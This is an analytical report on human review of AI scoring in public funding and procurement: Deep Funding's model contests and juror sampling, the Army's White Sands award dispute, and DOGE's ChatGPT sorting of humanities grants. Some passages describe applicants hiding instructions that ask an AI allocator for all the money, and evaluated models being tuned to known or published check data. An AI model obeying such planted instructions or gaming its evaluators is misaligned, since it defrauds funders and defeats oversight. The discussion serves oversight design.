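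Green's next premise is that people cannot provide the protection these rules promise. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He adds that explanations can increase people's trust in a machine even when it is wrong.

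There is also good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline whose software had sometimes displayed wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear what the caller said, which was not available to the software. Green acknowledges this case but treats it as an exception. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people added the most where they were better than the machine, so the case may be part of a pattern. Review may therefore work best on weak tools, which are the ones Green worries about. It offers less protection against a tool that is accurate on average but unfair to a particular group.

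Green infers from these premises that oversight rules create a false sense of security. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and needs to be sound in its own right if it can. The logic is strong, but to support his claim about governments' behaviour, Green would also need to compare what they do with and without oversight rules. Without a rule, an agency might reject a flawed tool or use it with nobody checking.

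Green also argues that oversight moves blame from leaders to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the law can hold both the reviewer and the agency responsible, and a named reviewer at least gives a rejected applicant someone to question.

Green accepts that human oversight can be improved to some extent, but notes that checking a machine that outperforms you is harder than doing the task yourself. He adds that even perfect review would lend respectability to tools that are unjust no matter how accurate they are. That objection carries weight against police surveillance, but less against scoring grant applications, which people have done for decades without anyone calling the activity itself unjust.

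Green proposes that an agency be required to show by experiment that people can oversee a tool, and then obtain public or democratic approval, before using it. He would rely mainly on algorithms where they are trustworthy and little discretion is needed. Where discretion matters, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm helped them. A public body could adopt this proposal even if it rejected his more pessimistic premises, since the experiments would show whether its own reviewers are an exception.

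### Remedies and the evidence for them

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have reviewers commit to a score before they see the machine's. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites two studies in which making a preliminary decision improved how people worked with an algorithm. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, uses this order. Reviewers finish their own evaluation, and the tool then shows it beside the machine's and highlights the differences. Nobody has published a test of whether this design improves decisions. Scoring first also saves no labour, because the reviewer still does the whole evaluation. A body that adopts this method should keep the original score on record so that any later shift towards the machine's score is visible.

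Another option is to show the reviewer evidence without a number, as AAAI-26 did, although the MIT Solve experiment suggests that persuasive text can also anchor reviewers. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. Having the machine list relevant passages for each criterion is probably safer than letting it argue for a conclusion. Even a list can steer people, since in experiments Green cites, risk scores made people give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

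Requiring written reasons can help or hurt, depending on when reviewers must give them. Some agencies require a justification only when staff override the machine, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring reasons for every decision removes that incentive. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, reduced automation bias. This is indirect support for requiring reasons every time, but no experiment described here has compared that with requiring them only for overrides. Reviewers could also paste in the machine's rationale, so their reasons should refer to something in the bid that rationale leaves out.

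Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, rather than help them do so. Airport security services already use this method by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. A council could alter a few machine scores, see whether reviewers notice, and restore the correct scores before making any decision. It also needs to count how often reviewers change correct scores, or someone who changes every score will look excellent. The test needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

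Showing reviewers random scores would test anchoring more directly. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes showing language models a random earlier score, always below the pass mark, and comparing their ratings with those they gave without it. The same design would work on officials reviewing past applications, where the result could not harm any applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends randomising what reviewers see, comparing reviewers with people who work without AI, and recording decision times, correction rates and the severity of errors.

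Reviewers need time to think for any of this to work. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on a machine, and MIT Solve's screeners were also working quickly. Scoring 300 grant applications on four criteria takes 100 hours at five minutes per score, or 10 hours at 30 seconds. An agency that budgets 10 hours has in effect chosen automated scoring. If it doesn't have 100 hours, it can have people check a sample properly, as Deep Funding does.

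## Deep Funding, where people check a sample of machine scores

Deep Funding is a method for dividing donations among the smaller open-source projects that a large software system depends on. There can be thousands of these projects, too many for any panel to assess one by one. The method comes from the community around Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger shared by many computers) that also runs programs. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, provided the original idea and much of the first money. In a 2025 essay, he described the principle as using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Competing models score every project, people judge a small sample, and the models that best match those judgments determine how the money is divided.

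*Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, by one of the organisers, compares Deep Funding to a teacher with 1,000 assignments to grade and time for only 100. Several models grade all 1,000, and the model whose grades are closest to the teacher's on those 100 sets the grades for the rest. People use the sample to choose which system does the scoring, whereas in an ordinary spot check they use it to look for mistakes in one system's scores.

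### From a list of projects to a payment

The organisers first map which projects Ethereum relies on directly and which other software each of those uses. Their first pilot had 34 central projects and about 4,300 in all. Model builders then submit a share for every project, and the shares must add up to 1. These shares, called weights in Deep Funding's documents, work like support scores on a single criterion, value to Ethereum. Jurors see two projects at a time, pick the more valuable one and estimate how many times more valuable it is.

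Part of each project's payment goes to the software it depends on. In an example from the organisers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a project with a share of 0.1 in a pool of $350,000 is due $35,000. If its originality score is 80%, it keeps $28,000, and the projects it depends on divide the other $7,000.

Buterin prefers competing models because he expects applicants to attack a single one. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), he wrote in September 2025 that if one AI system allocated the money, people would hide instructions asking for all of it wherever they could. In an open market, an applicant would have to manipulate several models of unknown design, and a model that followed the hidden instructions would do worse in the competition if jurors happened to judge that project.

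### The rule for rewarding models

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, give the rule for the 2025 contest as squared error on a logarithmic scale. If a juror thinks project B is m times as valuable as project A, and a model gives them shares of w_B and w_A, the model's error on that comparison is

ln(w_B / w_A) − ln(m)

The organisers average the squared errors, and the entry with the lowest average wins. The logarithm makes doubling a ratio and halving it count as equally large errors.

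Suppose jurors compare a compiler, a library and a test tool. One model gives the three projects 60%, 30% and 10% of the money, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Comparison | Jurors' answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler to library | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Library to test tool | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Compiler to test tool | 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Average squared error** | | **0.05** | **0.24** |

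The first model wins. No model could match all three answers, because the first two imply that the compiler is six times as valuable as the test tool, while the third puts it at four times. The shares that come closest to matching all three are about 56%, 32% and 12%.

If the last answer had been 999 instead of 4, the closest shares would be about 91%, 8% and 1%. The library would lose three quarters of its money, even though no answer about it had changed. Allan Niemerg, who built a later version of the jurors' app, reports a similar real case in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool. Combined with the other answers, that comparison gave Solidity roughly 25% of all funding.

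In 2025 the organisers added a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a token for each project. When the round ends, each token pays out the share implied by the jurors' comparisons. If a token costs 3 cents and the jurors' share turns out to be 5%, the buyer gains 2 cents. Prices reflect what traders expect the jurors to decide, and the final prices determine how the money is divided. To calculate the jurors' shares, the market uses Huber loss, whose penalty for large errors grows in proportion to their size instead of their square. This limits the influence of a single extreme answer.

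The choice of formula greatly affects how the money is divided. David Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, notes in *Deep Funding* that Huber loss gave the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals 30% of the pilot's money, a share jurors found unreasonable. A contestant's squared-error fit to 374 comparisons gave the same repository 17%, though the two calculations may not have used the same comparisons.

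### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The early figures come from *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025), by a volunteer who helped design the jury process, and the later ones from the organisers and Niemerg. The first two columns may include some of the same comparisons.

| | First jury, December 2024 to March 2025 | Trial run, late 2025 | GG24, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 35 central, 144 dependencies | 45 | 98 central, plus dependencies |
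| Jurors | 51 | about 45 | about 50 |
| Judgments | 611 | about 700 | about 500 |
| Money | $170,000 committed | amount not stated | $350,000 set aside |

GG24 is the 24th funding round of Gitcoin, an organisation that supports open-source software. The organisers report that the winning model from the trial run divided money among the 45 projects, but they don't say how much, and elsewhere they describe GG24 as the first round to distribute any money. The GG24 money can't be distributed until Gitcoin's next round ends, and no final allocation seems to have been published.

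The organisers also used a model to help decide which projects could take part in GG24. The winning trial model cut 201 candidates to 80, and the organisers removed 27 of those because they were inactive or were apps. They carried over 44 earlier projects without checking them and added Deep Funding's own software so that the method could help fund itself. The method may need the money, but the organisers chose to make their own project eligible for payment.

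Jurors on the first jury agreed far more often about dependencies than about the central projects, which get most of the money. When two jurors compared the same pair of dependencies, they picked the same one 89% of the time, based on 28 pairs. For central projects, they agreed on 63% of 60 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, the true figure for central projects could be anywhere from about 51% to 75%. Jurors who took longer did not give noticeably better answers.

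Jurors' estimates of how much more valuable one project was than another were even less reliable. Niemerg found that the typical juror in the trial run called one project five times as valuable as the other, while the shares that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin calculated the shares that minimized squared error on 374 comparisons, and the average squared error was still 4.22. An error of that size means missing a juror's ratio by a factor of about eight. No single set of shares could have fitted those answers better, because the jurors contradicted one another.

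One team of contestants also argued that the organisers had split the comparisons unevenly between the data for building models and the data for judging them. Project maintainers said that lists of dependencies left out important software or included too much that was irrelevant. Niemerg's system later classed about 79% of 13,099 listed links between projects and dependencies as unused or indirect.

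Recruiting jurors was harder than improving the app. The app's public launch brought many visitors, but only about 20 people completed all the steps. Niemerg recommends that each project have someone complete the evaluation before it can receive money. If 98 people made ten comparisons each, every central project would appear in about 20 comparisons. But those jurors would be judging their competitors, so the organisers would have to check whether they were marking rivals down.

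### What a random check can find

If a share p of all scores is bad and people check n scores at random, the chance of finding at least one bad score is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 5% of the scores are bad, checking 60 finds at least one bad score with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are bad, the chance falls to 45%. The total number of scores hardly matters, so 60 checks work about as well on 12,000 scores as on 1,200.

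Checking a random sample of scores corrects only the errors that happen to be in it. If a funder has 1,200 support scores and 5% are bad, 60 random checks will find three of the 60 bad scores on average and leave 57 in place. To fix the rest, the funder has to find the cause and rescore at least the affected criterion.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises a bad score when she sees one. If she misses half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 120 checks. Deep Funding's jurors often disagreed, so a funder should have two people judge part of the sample independently to find out how good its checkers are.

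Above all, nobody who can influence the scores may know beforehand which ones people will check. A model builder who knew could get those scores right and enter anything for the rest, and the check would find no errors. Yeung and colleagues compare traders to students who must study every topic because any of them might be on the exam.

Some of the jury figures used to score the 2026 contest were public. A contestant reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that changing the figures for projects outside the evaluation set had no effect on the current leaderboard score. On the evaluation set, the error could not go below about 0.00000000016, apparently because the published jury figures were rounded. Contestants could therefore improve their leaderboard scores by copying the published figures, though new jury data may still change the final ranking.

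Testing on hidden answers exposed a weak model in the 2025 contest. One entry reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but earned no points on the final one, and its builder concluded that it had fitted the visible data too closely. But the final ranking used only about 220 of the 628 published comparisons, too few to reliably separate models of similar accuracy. Suppose one model would agree with jurors on 70% of all possible pairs and another on 65%. If their errors are unrelated, the worse model would still score higher on 220 pairs about 13% of the time.

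A sample can also be large enough to compare models but too small to provide much information about a particular project. In the trial run, each project appeared in about 31 comparisons on average. By the time of the status report, GG24 had about 200 comparisons for its 98 central projects, an average of about four appearances each, and about 240 judgments for thousands of dependencies.

### How much control the jurors have

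Gitcoin's *Deep Funding* describes the jurors' role as oversight by random auditing. The jurors have real influence, because people whose models don't fit their judgments lose money or prizes. But they can choose only among the models people submit, and the organisers choose the formula and the list of projects. In GG24 a committee of three, including one of the round's operators, decides which of the jurors' judgments count, keeping those with strong rationales. The organisers acknowledge that this committee has significant power and call its present membership a stopgap.

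Yeung and colleagues argue that the market filters out the noise in jurors' estimates. In their model, jurors' estimates of a project's share average w + b, where w is the true value and b is the jurors' bias. A trader who knew the bias would bid w + b. If the jurors' identities stay secret, they argue, traders cannot know the bias and will bid w, so prices will be more accurate than the jurors' estimates.

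This is plausible for the quirks of individual jurors, but not for tastes that most of them share. Traders can learn shared tastes from the published comparisons and earn more by following them. duemelin's entry used no information about the projects except the jurors' answers, yet it put widely used core software at the top. That software may have deserved its place, but the same method would also have put it there if the jurors had merely overrated famous names.

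The organisers could answer that matching the jurors is the whole purpose. *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* treats a model as aligned if it accurately predicts its operators' decisions. That is a good answer where the question is one of values and the jury has the authority to settle it. But matching the jurors doesn't show that the money will do any good, and Gasquez points out that Deep Funding has no process for testing its final shares. He also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly according to the comparisons. That seems simpler for 45 projects with 31 comparisons each, but there are too few comparisons to do it for thousands of dependencies.

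The jurors' judgments were not fully independent of AI either. Niemerg's app shows them an AI-written summary of each project and a suggested answer, including the ratio. He based the suggestions on Gasquez's earlier figures and told the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. For dependencies, the app fills in AI-generated shares and asks maintainers to correct them. Niemerg reports that this takes them far less effort, since they correct perhaps four to seven entries instead of comparing dozens of dependencies. But it also creates the anchoring described earlier, which favors any model close to the suggested figures. The contestant with the near-zero error recommended keeping the starting values as the main guess. In that case, people may be choosing the model that best predicts numbers another model gave them.

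Traders could also manipulate the market. When the organisers wrote their status report, trades totalled only about $1,500, while one percentage point of the pool was worth $3,500. A project that could raise its share by a point for less than $3,500 would profit even if it lost its whole stake. The organisers reply that other traders can profit by betting against the manipulation, but this works only if enough of them are watching. Gitcoin also lets an evaluator's judgment override the market price when it suspects manipulation or when prices swing sharply.

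Most projects will receive a share without a written reason. Jurors explain some of their comparisons, but the share is a market price. Yeung and colleagues answer that anyone who thinks a share is wrong can trade against it or pay for a jury to evaluate it, but a small project may not have the money to do either. That may be tolerable when a donor is giving money away, because no project is owed any of it. A public body that used the same method for grants or contracts would need to offer rejected applicants a free review by a person who reads the whole application and gives reasons.

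## The US Army's White Sands contract and its AI evaluations

A company that loses a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Both judge the decision mainly from the administrative record, the file of documents behind it. In 2026 a losing bidder for work at the Army's White Sands missile range argued that an AI tool had introduced errors into the evaluation. The court had to decide whether the tool's reports belonged in the record and whether they affected the outcome.

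### Two strong bids

White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico is the US military's largest open-air test range on land. In May 2025 the Army invited bids for engineering support there for up to five and a half years. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), three firms bid, including TRAX and Southwest Range Services, which was already doing the work.

The Army ranked its criteria in words instead of giving them weights. Mission capability was "significantly more important" than past performance, which was more important than the use of small businesses. Together these three were significantly more important than cost. This doesn't show how cost compares with any one of them, so even someone using a formula that turns a ranking into weights would have had to guess where cost ranked.

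An evaluation board read the proposals, recorded their strengths and weaknesses, and rated them. A single official, the source selection authority, then compared the proposals and chose the winner. TRAX and Southwest Range received the same overall rating on every criterion except cost, so the choice depended on cost and on the details of mission capability.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
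| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
| Evaluated cost | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The official decided that Southwest Range's technical lead was worth an extra $29.4 million, about 7% more than TRAX's price.

The board gave TRAX its only weakness by mistake, criticising the firm for planning to reorganise the existing workforce by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX pointed out that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army admitted the mistake but called it a "harmless error", and GAO agreed in May 2026 that it was not why TRAX lost the contract. The official had not mentioned the weakness when explaining why Southwest Range was better, and continuity of operations mattered much less than management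 and staffing.

GAO asks whether the loser would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. In the flood example, the council can answer a similar question by correcting a support score and adding up the totals again. At White Sands nobody could do this. Let V be the value in dollars that the official placed on Southwest Range's technical lead, and x the share of that lead that came from the mistaken weakness. Correcting the mistake would have changed the winner if

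V × (1 − x) < $29.4 million

If the official thought the lead was worth $35 million, the weakness had to account for more than 16% of it, rising to more than half if he thought the lead was worth $60 million. He did not have to put a figure on V, because federal rules do not require officials to quantify such trade-offs.

GAO relied on his written reasons instead. They are reasonable evidence, although a weakness can lower someone's opinion of a bid without appearing in the explanation. The other findings suggest that GAO was probably right, since Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one.

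### An AI test on live proposals

TRAX then filed a court complaint in late July, alleging that the Army had used an AI tool that hallucinated, or made things up, and so made TRAX's bid look weaker than it was, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). TRAX thought the tool had invented the mistaken weakness and that nobody on the board had checked it. The Army said that the source selection authority had not used AI. TRAX complained that the Army "refused to say" whether the board had, Federal News Network reports. The board's conduct mattered because, in TRAX's view, the source selection authority had simply adopted its findings.

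The Army had assigned an analyst to test FAST TRACK, an AI platform, for possible use in future contract competitions, and the analyst ran it on all three proposals. According to National Law Review, the government's account of this test changed during the lawsuit. The government first told the court that the board had seen only one of the resulting reports and had found it "not useable". Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two board members.

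The government also claimed that the analyst produced the reports only after the board had finished its evaluations. The court thought this unlikely because the board's final evaluation of one bidder overlapped with the AI report on that bidder. The inference is sensible, but the overlap can't prove which text came first, since the AI tool could have repeated the board's wording if someone had given it the board's draft. A reliable record of when each document was created and what the tool was given to read would have settled the question.

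The Army could have tested how well FAST TRACK worked without creating this problem. It could have used proposals from a finished competition, as UKRI plans to do with past grant applications. With live proposals, it could have sealed the reports until it had awarded the contract.

### Considering a report and relying on it

The government wanted to leave the AI reports out of the record, arguing that they had played no part in the decision. The court rejected this argument in a ruling reissued publicly on 22 September 2026. The reports assessed the actual proposals, the analyst had probably produced them while the evaluation was still under way, and officials involved in the decision had received them. The whole board had met to look at one. The court said that whether the board found the report useful had "no bearing on whether it was considered".

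This distinction is practical because an outsider can check whether an official received a report, whereas reliance happens in the official's mind. Only officials can attest to their own reliance, and they have a reason to deny it. Even an honest denial may be wrong, because someone who dismisses a report as unreliable can still be anchored by its conclusions.

One objection is that the test is too broad. For the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range, it was enough that three people had received them, and an official can receive a report without opening it. An agency might also stop testing new tools if every failed test could lead to a lawsuit. But adding three reports to a file takes almost no work, and leaving them out would have let the government decide for itself whether its denial was true. An agency worried about lawsuits can easily keep its tests away from the people making the decision.

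Getting such reports into the record can still be hard for a losing bidder. According to an order in another case, which OrangeSlices AI reproduces, courts presume that the government's record is complete unless a bidder has "clear evidence" that something is missing. A bidder who has never seen an AI report may struggle to find clear evidence that it exists. TRAX succeeded partly because the government's later declarations revealed who had received the reports. National Law Review adds that the ruling does not require agencies to preserve or hand over every AI analysis. An agency that routinely deletes reports could therefore leave a court with little to examine.

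### Why TRAX still lost

Once the reports were in the record, the court could compare them with the board's evaluations. Several passages in the evaluation of the third bidder matched the AI report on that bidder almost sentence for sentence. That makes it hard to believe the board had found the report useless and set it aside.

The matching text did not help TRAX, which had lost to Southwest Range, not the third bidder. The evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range shared little wording with the AI reports on those two companies. TRAX could not trace any error in the findings it challenged to the AI tool. This apparently includes the weakness about mirroring, which may have been an ordinary human mistake. The court held that "more is needed" to show improper reliance on AI.

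TRAX also pointed to similar conclusions in the AI reports and the evaluations, but these are weak evidence of copying. Suppose an evaluator working alone would agree with the AI on a particular point 70% of the time, because both are reading the same proposal, while an evaluator who copies would always agree. Agreement on that point then multiplies the odds of copying by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If copying and independent work seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of copying rises only from 50% to 59%. Matching sentences are much stronger evidence, because two writers seldom produce the same sentence by chance unless both are quoting the proposal.

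Little shared wording, however, is only weak evidence that the evaluator worked independently. The court's comparison could catch someone who pasted in text, but not someone who accepted a machine's conclusion and reworded it or had a chatbot reword it.

TRAX had asked the court to give the Army's findings less deference because AI might have influenced them. The court refused because TRAX had not shown that AI use undermined the findings it was challenging. Judges defer to evaluators partly because evaluators have expertise and have used it, so in principle there is a good argument for giving less deference to a finding that nobody on the board made. But if the mere possibility of AI use were enough, an agency could lose deference on findings that its evaluators had reached by themselves.

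The Court of Federal Claims is a trial court, so other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to. A second article in National Law Review wrongly calls it an appellate court. On 5 October the court issued a separate order asking for more information about the government's declarations, which suggests it was not satisfied with the changing account. Coverage of the case does not mention an appeal.

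### Independent judgement and the burden of proof

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. Under section 15.308, the source selection authority's decision must represent that official's "independent judgment" and must be documented with reasons. The official may use reports and analyses prepared by others, since nobody could study every page of every bid for a large contract.

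The section therefore protects the last step of the process better than the earlier ones. Suppose a board copies ten findings from an AI system, and an official who does not know this uses them to compare the bids carefully. The official makes the comparison, but the facts and opinions behind it came from the AI system. To exercise real judgement, the official must be able to tell which findings a person has checked. An agency can show this by marking every finding that began as AI output and naming the person who checked it against the proposal.

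Before the ruling, the lawyer Ira Rushing told Federal News Network that agencies would have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed whatever the AI produced. The court did not require this of the Army. TRAX had to show that AI had caused an error or undermined a finding, and it had to rely on documents that the Army had created and at first tried to leave out of the record. This is hard for a bidder to show if the agency has kept no records of how its evaluators worked.

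A losing bidder may have a better case if the agency failed to explain its evaluation. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January ruling in which the same court blocked a different Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it. The losing bidder, Eleit Technology, did not need to show that a machine had caused an error.

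Language models weaken this safeguard because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any rating in seconds. A detailed explanation used to be some evidence that an evaluator had spent time on the bid. If a machine may have written it, a court can still check whether the reasons fit the proposal, but the explanation is much weaker evidence that a person thought about them.

Most protests that GAO decides fail, whether or not AI is involved. In fiscal year 2026, GAO upheld 43 of the 412 protests it decided on their merits, or about 10%, according to National Law Review's *GAO's FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*. About half of all protesters obtained some relief, usually because the agency chose to correct its own process before GAO ruled. Agencies don't have to report why they do this. An agency that discovered an AI error in its evaluation could repeat the work without any public decision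 mentioning AI, so published cases probably understate how often such errors happen.

### Records that distinguish checking from copying

A public body that uses hybrid scoring may one day have to show that its reviewers did more than approve the AI system's output. A signature on the final score is not enough, because a careless reviewer would sign it too. The following records would give an outsider much more evidence.

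| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Each AI report, with its date, the version of the tool and the material it was given | Whether the machine's text came before the reviewer's |
| A log of who opened the report and when | Whose judgement it could have influenced |
| The reviewer's own score and reasons, saved before opening the report | Whether the score moved towards the machine's |
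| A page reference for every strength and weakness | Whether the document supports the finding |
| The machine's findings that the reviewer rejected, with reasons | Whether the reviewer ever disagreed |

Page references take little effort to provide and catch mistakes by people as well as by machines. For example, TRAX also complained that the Army had credited Southwest Range with promising to keep 100% of the current workforce when its proposal promised only 97%. GAO looked up the passages and found a clear commitment to keep everyone. It also found that the 97% was the share of workers the firm had kept when an earlier contract began in 2019. The same check would have exposed the mirroring mistake, because the relevant section of TRAX's proposal contained nothing to support it.

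A page reference shows that a finding is accurate but not who made the judgement. The most useful record of that is the score the reviewer gave before seeing the machine's. The engineer moved halfway from 60 towards the machine's 52. If the council keeps only the final 56, an outsider may take its difference from the machine's score as proof that the engineer judged independently.

To save time, a public body can require reviewers to score only a random sample before they open the AI report. With 1,200 support scores, reviewers might assign 120 before opening the report and the rest afterwards. The average change in those 120 scores after reviewers read the report would show how strongly the AI influences them.

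Rejected findings are informative too. Suppose tests have shown that about one in ten of a tool's findings is wrong, and a reviewer accepts all 40 findings about a bid. If errors are independent, the chance that none of the 40 is wrong is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. The reviewer has therefore almost certainly accepted at least one bad finding. That might happen to a careful reviewer on one bid, because some errors are hard to spot. If it happens on every bid, the reviews are adding little.

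Reviewers who know that a court may read these records of their first impressions may write less candidly, or change their scores less often for fear of looking indecisive. A public body can reduce this problem by telling reviewers that it expects some scores to change and asking them to explain each change in a sentence. The record should make it easy to see when a reviewer changed a score for a good reason, such as the machine finding a page the reviewer had overlooked.

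### Federal rules on AI in bid evaluation

The FAR contains no rule on how agencies may use AI when they evaluate bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that industry and legal experts called on the FAR Council in October 2026 to set standards. Without a rule, a bidder finds it harder to argue that using AI was itself unlawful, but the agency must still be able to defend the resulting evaluation.

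Some disclosure rules already exist outside the FAR. The White House's Office of Management and Budget has rules for "high-impact" uses of AI that include minimum practices for managing risk. David Timm, a procurement lawyer, warned in a Washington Technology op-ed that few civilian agencies report AI in bid evaluation as high-impact. He concludes that agencies have either not adopted those practices or not disclosed them. The Defense Department has said in several recent invitations to bid that it uses AI to help evaluate bids.

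Bidders who only suspect that an agency used AI have little evidence to support a protest. Before the TRAX ruling, the contractor Salient CRGT alleged to GAO that part of the Defense Department had used AI instead of people to evaluate bids. GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026, so it did not decide whether such an evaluation would be acceptable.

Alan Chvotkin, another procurement lawyer, wants agencies to say in the invitation to bid whether they will use AI and for what. He notes that checking whether a bid contains the required documents is very different from evaluating its quality. He also wants agencies to explain how people validated the AI's recommendations. For now, National Law Review advises losing bidders to ask about this in the debriefing, the meeting where an agency explains its decision. They can ask whether a report on their bid exists,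 when the agency produced it and who read it.

A rule could require agencies to give those answers even when bidders don't know to ask for them. The timing would matter, because bidders who knew the tool in advance could test drafts on it. An agency could announce beforehand which criteria AI will help to evaluate, and give each bidder the AI report on its own bid after the award. Bidders would then get the report in time to challenge the decision, without being able to use it to tailor their proposals to the tool.

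## The humanities grants sorted with ChatGPT

TRAX could not show that AI had caused it to lose the White Sands contract, but in the humanities grants case a chatbot's answers went straight into the lists of grants to cancel. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds historians, writers, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up that January, chose which grants to cancel. Grantees sued, and Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. Her ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes how the sorting worked.

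### How DOGE chose the grants

Presidential orders had required agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and related subjects, but did not cancel any at that stage.

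Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before, and neither read the grant applications. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and made a list called "Craziest Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave it each grant's short description from NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it.

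Fox put the answers into the final lists alongside the staff's ratings. Nobody told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose explanation showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request, and DOGE sent out the cancellation letters under McDonald's name.

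### The anthology of Holocaust fiction

One of the grants supported *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. Its description mentioned bearing witness, remembering the victims and living on after the destruction. ChatGPT answered yes, because the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights witnessing, memory and resilience. The part of the explanation that McMahon quotes is 126 characters long, which exceeds Fox's limit.

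The explanation summarizes the book accurately but gives no reason for counting such a book as DEI. Whether it counts depends on the definition. The answer should be no if a grant counts only when it pays for something like diversity training, and yes if any project about a minority counts. Someone reading the spreadsheet could not tell which definition ChatGPT had applied.

McDonald disagreed with several similar classifications. He testified that a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall University was neither DEI nor wasteful. He also rejected the DEI label for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the Civil War. Fox thought that documentary was DEI because it focused on "a singular race", and said much the same of a film about Jewish women in slave labour. Fox would probably have labelled the anthology DEI himself, so ChatGPT may have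 saved him some reading without changing the result.

### One criterion with all the weight

DOGE in effect scored each grant on a single criterion, with two possible scores and a weight of 1, so one wrong answer was enough to cancel a grant. In the flood example, an error of 100 points on public acceptance would change the total by only 10.

The words "at all" made such errors more likely because they set the cut-off just above 0 on a scale from 0 (no connection with DEI) to 100 (a project devoted to it). A whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" pavilion around a whale skeleton got the same yes as a project on racial equality would have. The staff's four ratings had at least allowed for degrees of connection.

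ChatGPT's answers could also add grants to the staff's list but not remove any. Suppose the staff wrongly flag 10% of unrelated grants, and the model then wrongly flags 30% of the unrelated grants that the staff had passed. The share wrongly flagged is

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.30) = 0.37

or 37%. A second opinion usually helps to reduce errors, but this way of using one multiplies them. When the staff had written "not applicable" and ChatGPT said yes, the disagreement was a good reason to open the application.

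A single criterion also leaves out all other relevant factors. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer, had already received $50,000 of his $60,000 grant. Cancelling the rest saved $10,000 and put at risk a book the public had mostly paid for. Comparing the remaining cost with the remaining benefit would have favoured letting him finish.

A grant had little protection even if ChatGPT answered that it was not DEI. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon counts 1,057 that it cancelled as DEI. Of the roughly 460 others, about one in eleven survived. Most of the 460 were apparently cancelled just because they had been awarded under Biden. More accurate answers from ChatGPT would therefore have saved few grants unless DOGE had also stopped cancelling them for that reason.
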